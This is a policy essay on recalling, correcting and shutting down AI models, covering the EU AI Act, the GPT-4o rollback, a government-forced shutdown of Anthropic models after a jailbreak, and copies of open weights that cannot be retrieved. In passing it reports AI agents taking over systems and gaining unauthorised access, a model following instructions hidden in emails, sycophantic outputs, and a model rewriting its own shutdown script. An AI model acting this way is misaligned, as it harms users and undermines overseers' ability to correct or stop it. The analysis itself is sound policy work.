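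The broad reading is more convincing, because if a recall required nothing more than a withdrawal, the extra word would be pointless. It also fits the purpose of the power, which is to deal with dangerous models that people already use. But there must be a limit to what a provider has to attempt. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus suggests one in a passage about a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. When users get around the safeguards, providers have to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, and the passage gives "open-source releases" as an example. Lawmakers evidently accepted that a company can do less about software it has given away. The passage doesn't apply to Article 93, but a court might borrow the idea.

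For a hosted model, the two readings differ little in practice, because a provider that switches off version 4.1 for European users stops both new supply and existing use. The difference matters much more when a bank runs the weights on its own servers. Even on the broad reading, the Commission can only send its request to the provider, and having a copy doesn't by itself make the bank a provider. The provider might have to tell the bank to delete version 4.1, but Article 93 doesn't require the bank to comply.

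A national authority might be able to act against the bank instead, because what the bank has built from the weights is probably an AI system. The authority would have to show that the bank's system presented a risk, then do the same for every other business with a copy of the weights. Private users would be even harder to act against, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A student with the weights on a home computer, for example, isn't a deployer.

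The Commission has more options when the same company provides both a chatbot and the model behind it. The AI Office enforces the rules on banned practices and transparency for such systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A chatbot is a system, so the Act's definition of recall clearly covers it. If the chatbot broke one of those rules, the Commission could perhaps recall it without deciding what it means to recall a model.

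Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 93, which makes the request close to an order in practice. NHTSA's requests to carmakers work in much the same way, except that NHTSA can eventually order the recall. If a rich company would rather pay the fine, Article 93 gives the Commission no further step, so the Commission would have to rely on an urgent order and hope that the courts upheld it.

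### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission had few people for this work when its powers took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some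 questions dealt with safety and security, and others with copyright and transparency. Cornelißen cites a report that most of the requests went to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not say at the time whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, which by then included the takeover of DseWiki. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. Regnier didn't threaten to recall any specific model, and the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, which it would need to know before it could recall one.

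In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic while looking into the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

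Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to check companies' statements for itself, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models.

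On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had therefore not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a binding commitment, a fine or a recall.

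This record isn't necessarily a sign of weakness, since any product investigation starts by asking the maker what it knows, and NHTSA often takes far longer than four months. The two cases may also be a poor test of the recall power. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Act may not cover models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before they go on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews this puts the tests outside the Act.

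People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support, because Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty is easiest to apply if the model later goes on sale or a version of it already has, and much harder to apply to an experiment that never leaves the company.

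Even if the Commission wins that argument, a recall would do little about a model that was never released, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could instead fine OpenAI or ask the company to build stronger test environments.

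## Correcting or shutting down a hosted model

The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or recall a model, but the provider has to work out how. If it controls the servers, it has many options short of switching the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort them into five groups. The last column applies each to version 4.1, the model that obeys instructions hidden in emails and forwards confidential files:

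| Type of correction | What a provider can do | For version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people, or admit only those on an approved list | Keep it only for customers whose staff check outgoing mail |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Cap the emails it can send in an hour |
| Limits on abilities | Filter outputs, or stop the model from setting its own tasks | Block messages that contain confidential files |
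| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off outside tools | Disconnect it from email |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power or delete it | Switch it off for everyone |

A provider can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case, O'Brien and colleagues describe a company that finds criminals running large groups of agents on its model. The company caps the number of prompts per hour but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers get round a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company removes the model for everyone, including trusted customers, because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

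The company has to do most of the work of a shutdown before an emergency. It has to decide who can order a shutdown and what would trigger one, write this power into its contracts, and arrange a substitute for customers. Some limits should take effect automatically, because an automated system can do a lot of damage before a manager reads the alert.

O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses came to depend on them. Hardly anyone had built anything on Tay, a chatbot Microsoft took offline after 16 hours in 2016, or Galactica, a model for scientific writing that Meta took down after three days in 2022. Since 2023, providers have used the milder corrections more often, especially approved lists and filters, but two later cases involved models with huge numbers of users.

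### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without an order from a regulator. It had finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users quickly noticed and posted examples online.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted around four days.

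OpenAI explained the failure in a review published that May. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give better ratings to a model that agrees with them. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

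The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured the same approval that had caused the fault. A drug company would have a similar problem if it tested an addictive painkiller by asking patients whether they wanted more.

The rollback worked well as a field correction. OpenAI had an earlier version ready, as Airbus did with the A320, and could restore it without users having to do anything. It also explained publicly what had gone wrong, but only after a public outcry. If the fault had been harder to spot than flattery, users might not have complained and outsiders might never have heard about it.

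### Off in one evening

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to repair their own software.

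Anthropic was already on bad terms with the US government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and that the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Officials also distrusted its choice of partners. One of the roughly 50 organisations it had added to a government-approved list of 111 was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch.

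Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives much of the detail of what happened next. Times are Eastern:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that his researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
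| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline worldwide |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models anywhere, including in Anthropic's own offices, but it did not order a shutdown. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that evening, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The shutdown reached every user in under five hours, while no carmaker could complete a recall that fully in five years.

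### Two accounts of the weakness

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had found one that led Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account in a post reported by Tom's Hardware and Fortune (2026). He said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials told Politico that they had begged the company for hours before acting. Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon also called senior officials to raise concerns.

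Lutnick's letter gave a different reason: the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China could try to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Concerns about foreign access and the jailbreak are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A better filter might stop the jailbreak, whereas keeping out Chinese spies would require better checks on customers.

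Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as narrow and the weaknesses as minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

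Anthropic had an obvious stake in that result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

In ordinary product law, pointing out that rival products have the same fault would be a poor defence, because a kettle that catches fire is dangerous even if every other kettle does too. Misuse is different because an attacker who loses one model can switch to another. If eight other models could do the same job, removing Fable would hardly have slowed attackers down. Amazon's examples could still have understated the danger, since the same technique might have unlocked something worse that nobody had tried in Fable's first three days. Anthropic's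 later review found that the technique hadn't exposed any of the model's unique abilities.

### Export law as a recall power

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Amodei and others discussed the need for a way to recall dangerous models, but Congress never passed a law to create one. The Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 instead. Under rules based on that act, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never issued one this broad.

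Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the export regulations deals with military-intelligence uses in listed countries, and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The greatest doubt is whether anything was exported. When a user in Canada asks Fable a question, the weights stay on the server and only an answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

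The government could answer that access gives away the technology, because somebody who collects enough of a model's outputs can use them to train a copy. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner that version as an export of the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require proof that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers.

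The order was also much wider than section 744.22 suggests. It required a licence for every foreigner in the world, including, for example, a Norwegian nurse asking Fable about a rota. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but can find no precedent for using that fear to justify such a broad requirement.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department lifted the controls.

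Export law was an awkward tool for this, even if using it was legal. It governs who may receive a product, while recall law covers whether the product is safe and how to make it safe. The letter could therefore ban the models without identifying a defect or how Anthropic should repair it.

### The terms of return

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office among the participants in the technical talks. It also describes personality clashes and poor communication.

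Mythos came back online first, and Fable stayed offline for another five days. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

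Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Lutnick's final letter, which Reuters saw, set three conditions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also offered to let government officials test its most capable new models and their safeguards before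 release.

### Compared with an ordinary recall

NHTSA bases its car recalls on investigations by its own engineers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had found inadequate, though strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

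The government never stated a standard that other companies could apply to their own models. Every model has some jailbreaks, so a rule that banned any model with one would ban them all. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos's abilities. That gives companies a rough threshold for ability, but not for how reliable their safeguards must be.

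Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Product regulators similarly weigh the severity of a harm against its likelihood, but here the companies that would have to withdraw their models are writing the scale. Under the proposal, Anthropic would start work on protections immediately after the worst kind of jailbreak, but there is no set score at which a model should be taken offline.

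The government also did not publish its reasons. The public learned the letter's contents because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Some secrecy was sensible, since a full description of the jailbreak would have helped attackers. But the FAA explains in a few paragraphs why an aircraft is unsafe, and the Commerce Department could have described the danger without revealing the method.

Milder remedies were available on the first day. Amazon's jailbreak affected Fable, but the order also removed Mythos, which only trusted partners could use. Two weeks later the department restored access to Mythos for an approved list, and it could have limited access to such a list from the start. Anthropic could also have offered more. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the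 problem. With hindsight, Anthropic might have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 for a few days while both sides tested the jailbreak.

Anthropic's practical way to appeal was to telephone the officials who had issued the order. A court challenge would have been slow and difficult, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of agencies. A challenger can mainly argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion LegalTech does in its lawsuit. A carmaker, by contrast, can dispute NHTSA's initial decision before the agency orders a recall.

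On 18 June four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process the law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler said in July that the letter needed no formal approval from other departments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted on the day the controls ended that it wasn't clear which changes had satisfied officials.

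The new classifier is the most concrete part of the remedy, but its 99% success rate against one known technique is little evidence that it will work against the next one. Waymo had the same difficulty with closed freeway lanes. The FAA, by contrast, published exactly what each 737 MAX needed before it could fly again.

### The case for acting first

The government had some good reasons to hurry. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from inventing a problem. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and an attacker could have tried a jailbreak within minutes of learning about it. If officials had waited for a full evaluation, they might have repeated the mistake the FAA made after the first 737 MAX crash.

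A simple calculation can support a shutdown even if the weakness is probably harmless:

expected harm of waiting = chance that the weakness is serious × harm if it is

Suppose officials need three days to test a jailbreak. They think there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is serious, in which case attackers would do $2 billion of damage in that time. Leaving the model on would therefore cost $100 million on average. If a shutdown costs users $20 million a day, three days would cost $60 million, so the government should shut the model down. But if the tests lower the officials' estimate to 1 in 1,000, leaving the model on for another three days would cost only $2 million on average, and the shutdown should end. These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones precisely in an afternoon.

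Uncertainty can justify an order on a Friday evening, but the justification weakens as evidence comes in. Anthropic had already claimed on 12 June that other models could do the same things, and officials could have checked that claim over a weekend. It is harder to see why Fable had to stay off for two and a half weeks.

Other regulators can act quickly too, but they normally follow up with a proper procedure, as the FAA does after an emergency directive. An American law for AI could let officials stop a model for, say, seven days on credible evidence, and require them to publish findings before extending the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls for such a temporary power, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. It concedes that the action against Anthropic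 may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the earlier feud makes it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. A stated standard would have helped the government as much as Anthropic, because officials could have used it to show that they were treating the company like any other.

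### Licensing in practice

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The order stated that it did not impose mandatory licensing on new models, and it called for a voluntary framework instead. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a group led by the NSA was to design the framework, and developers could give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release.

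After the shutdown, taking part in the voluntary programme looked much less optional. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". A general release needed the administration's approval, which came in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the executive order's pathway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the supposedly voluntary programme as an involuntary system of approval.

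Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress developed this argument in August and returned to it in October. He argued that no single step amounted to a licence, but together the government was deciding what standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when it could be released to the public. By then the administration had finished its framework but refused to publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore can't tell which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

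"De facto licensing" seems a fair description. A regulator's threats aren't improper in themselves, and NHTSA relies on them too, but carmakers can read the law on defects and argue about what it means. Without a vote in Congress, the United States has moved AI some way from the system for cars, which can be sold without prior approval, towards the system for drugs, which need it.

The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so the government is putting the most pressure on the models that would be easiest to correct after release.

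It isn't obvious who should have the power to correct or shut down a hosted model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) weighs companies' commercial motives against the danger of governments deciding in secret. In June, Anthropic had a reason to play down a flaw in its new product, and the administration had a grudge against the company. An independent body like those that investigate air crashes would have been more credible than either.

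### When people depend on the model

The shutdown could have done much more damage. Fable had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have relied on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. The organisations that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems lost more, and Axios reports that the cyber defences of some American allies suffered.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) points out a contradiction. The administration made Anthropic cut off allied governments a week after declaring that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

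A fallback reduces these losses. Suppose 1,000 businesses each lose $500 an hour when a model goes down. A ten-hour shutdown costs them $5 million. If 800 of them can switch at once to an older model that does the work slightly worse, at a loss of $50 an hour each, the total falls to $1.4 million. Officials and managers will also hesitate less to order a shutdown if a hospital can carry on working.

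However, the older model may have the same flaw, in which case O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing it too. It may also respond differently to instructions written for the new model. Deployers should therefore test their fallback in advance, and those with critical services may need a fallback from a different provider.

Some users can't easily switch to another model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a companion, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It could do so because no safety problem had forced the removal. If OpenAI had found a dangerous flaw, it could still have given those users a warning and a few days of limited access, unless attackers could have exploited the flaw in the meantime.

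## Copies of a model that cannot be retrieved

Anthropic could turn off Fable in an evening because it had never published the weights. If it had, people would have kept their copies whatever the government ordered.

A provider can lose control in four ways. People download open weights, thieves steal closed ones, developers build derivative models, and users keep the answers a model has given them. The six steps of a recall hold up differently in each case:

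| Step | Downloaded weights | Stolen weights | Derivative models | Outputs and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Partly, if holders report problems | Rarely, because the thief hides | Partly, but reports may not name the original | Yes for a hosted model, from its logs |
| Assess | Yes | Yes, on the provider's own copy | Yes, but one derivative at a time | Partly |
| Decide | Yes | Yes | Unclear who decides | Yes |
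| Notify | Only by public notice | Only possible victims | Only builders who are known | Known users and likely victims |
| Remedy | Only if the holder agrees | No | Only if each builder agrees | Only by protecting the target |
| Verify | No | No | No | No, but a target can check its own defences |

### Downloaded weights

Suppose the provider of version 4.1, the model that obeys instructions hidden in emails, had published its weights. The provider could still study the flaw, decide that it was a defect and train a corrected version. Outside researchers could help more than they can with a hosted model, because they could examine the weights directly. But the provider would have no list of people to notify, everyone with a copy would choose whether to switch to the corrected version, and nobody could check who had deleted the old one.

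NTIA, a US agency for telecommunications policy, explained in a 2024 report on open models that people who have downloaded a model can still share it by other means after Hugging Face removes it. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users' computers send files directly to one another, so there was no single download page to close.

Microsoft researchers tried something close to a recall in April 2024, when they took down a model called WizardLM-2 about a day after publishing it because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded it, and they posted their own copies online. The same has happened with datasets. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of faces, in 2019, but researchers went on using copies and cleaned-up versions of it.

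A licence gives the provider little extra control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

The downloaded model may also behave worse than the hosted one, because the filters on the provider's servers don't come with the weights. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A regulator that monitored only the hosted service would therefore underestimate the risk from the copies.

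Popular models spread quickly. Özcan and colleagues report that in July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and that five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But download counts don't show how many people hold a model, because one company may download a file once and run it on a thousand machines, while another's software may download the same file every night.

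### Stolen weights

In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model. About a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files were already circulating through BitTorrent.

The LLaMA leak was at least easy to notice. A thief who broke into a company's servers would probably keep the weights secret, and the company would never see what the thief asked the model to do. The company might find signs of the theft in its network records, and could then test its own copy of the weights, with the safeguards removed, to see what the thief could do with the model.

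The provider can't expect a thief to replace a stolen model with a safer version. The police might seize a computer holding a copy, and websites have a clear legal reason to remove stolen files, since nobody had permission to share them. Neither measure would reach a copy that a foreign intelligence service kept to itself.

Shutting down the hosted model could even make things worse. If criminals stole the weights of Mythos and Anthropic then switched off the hosted version, the partners who use it for defence would lose access while the criminals kept their copy. Anthropic might do better to give more defenders access while warning the owners of vulnerable systems.

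### Derivative models

American companies already use many derivatives of Chinese open models, and the chairmen of two US House committees have investigated how hard it would be to remove them. Their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, covers Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. A developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. The chairmen conclude that these derivatives are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

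Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They base this on telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. For AI derivatives, the chairmen say that replacement can take months. Months at each company could add up to years across the economy, particularly if nobody knows which companies to start with. But some replacements should be much easier than replacing network equipment. A company that uses an unmodified model for simple customer questions may be able to switch in a day, while one that has fine-tuned the model on its own data will have to repeat the training and testing.

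Some developers make derivatives specifically to remove the original model's safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that thousands of these "uncensored" models are available on Hugging Face. Hundreds of them come from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. The House chairmen say that stripping the safeguards from a powerful new model by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars of computing. When other developers weaken safeguards by accident, standard tests often miss the change.

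A regulator can search automatically for exact copies of a model by comparing content hashes, but the search would miss a copy that someone had fine-tuned for another hour.

Imitations are even harder to trace, because they may contain none of the original's weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They took their public demo offline after little more than a week because of hosting costs and weak content filters, but other people had already built their own versions from the published code and data. The House chairmen cite federal findings that major Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' outputs on a large scale and reproduce the models' abilities.

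An imitation of version 4.1 may or may not have learned to obey instructions in emails. No one can tell from the original provider's assessment, so someone has to test each derivative. A rule like the FAA's for modified aircraft would work for a bank's fine-tuned model but not for one whose builder has hidden its origin.

### Answers that people already have

Suppose an attacker asks a hosted model to list the weaknesses in a hospital's software, and the provider blocks the account the next day. The attacker still has the list, but the provider can find it in its logs and send it to the hospital or the software's maker. Once the hospital repairs the weaknesses, the list is nearly useless to the attacker. This is a sort of field correction, except that the repair is made to the hospital's software instead of the model.

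The provider can also use the logs to correct bad advice. If some users were told to stop taking their heart medicine because of a faulty update, the provider could search for those conversations and send each user a correction. But the correction wouldn't help anyone who had already been harmed, and the provider can't find the conversations or contact the users when a model runs on a private machine.

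A software update cannot remove what someone has already learned about making a weapon. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recounts that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked. If they would have, deleting the model afterwards would not erase a written copy of them, and the authorities would have to concentrate on the materials and equipment needed to follow them.

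### Why 99% may not be enough

With cars, harm falls roughly in line with the number left unrepaired, and a car that nobody repairs is still only one car.

Weights are different when the danger is deliberate misuse. A single holder can copy the file onto a thousand machines or post it for everyone else, so it matters most whether anyone dangerous still has it. Suppose m people still hold the model, and each has an independent chance q of being both willing and able to do serious harm with it. As in the calculation for drug trials, the chance that none of them is dangerous is (1 − q)^m, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is:

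P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people hold a model and 1% of them are dangerous:

| Holders who delete the model | Copies left | Harm left if it fell as with cars | Chance that a dangerous holder remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 100% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |

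A 99% completion rate would be excellent for a car recall, but here it leaves 100 people with the model. If each has a 1% chance of being dangerous, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is. If each then gives a copy to one new person, who also has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that somebody dangerous has the model rises to 87%.

The result depends heavily on q. If one holder in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance that at least one holder is dangerous starts at 63%, and deleting 99% of the copies reduces it to 1%. A recall would then be worth the effort. When m × q is much smaller than 1, P is almost equal to m × q, so halving the number of copies roughly halves the risk, as it does with cars. Nobody knows q for a real model, but it presumably rises with the model's abilities, because few people could do serious harm with a weak one.

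Dangerous holders are also much less likely than others to delete their copies, whereas the formula treats all holders as equally likely to do so. If exactly 100 of the 10,000 holders are dangerous, and they all keep the model while everyone else deletes it, the completion rate is again 99%, but P is now 100%.

P is the chance that a dangerous person has the model, which isn't the same as the chance of an attack. That person might fail, or might have another model that works just as well.

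### How far the law can reach

Özcan and colleagues write that open models have "no undo button" and can't be contained after release. NTIA similarly concluded that once an ability appears in an open model, it may be impossible to remove it from all open models and their derivatives, so restrictions work best before the ability appears. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including insufficient safeguards for irreversible release and the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

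MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to enforce a ban. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's claim that weights, once published, "are shared globally in minutes", and that a US ban would therefore stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy replies that people need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and a ban can reach both. He adds that ordinary companies would avoid an illegal model. He concedes that American law can't easily reach companies and customers abroad, and wants the United States to cooperate with China on this.

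For accidental harm, MacCarthy's reply is mostly right. A business that runs version 4.1 doesn't want it to send confidential files to strangers, so it has good reason to follow a warning. Businesses also account for most of the use of many models. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 holders are businesses, and they run 95% of the jobs in which the flaw could leak a file. If all of them switch to version 4.2 and none of the other holders do, the completion rate is only 5%, but leaks fall by about 95%. For accidents, a regulator should therefore measure how much use has moved to the safe version rather than how many copies remain.

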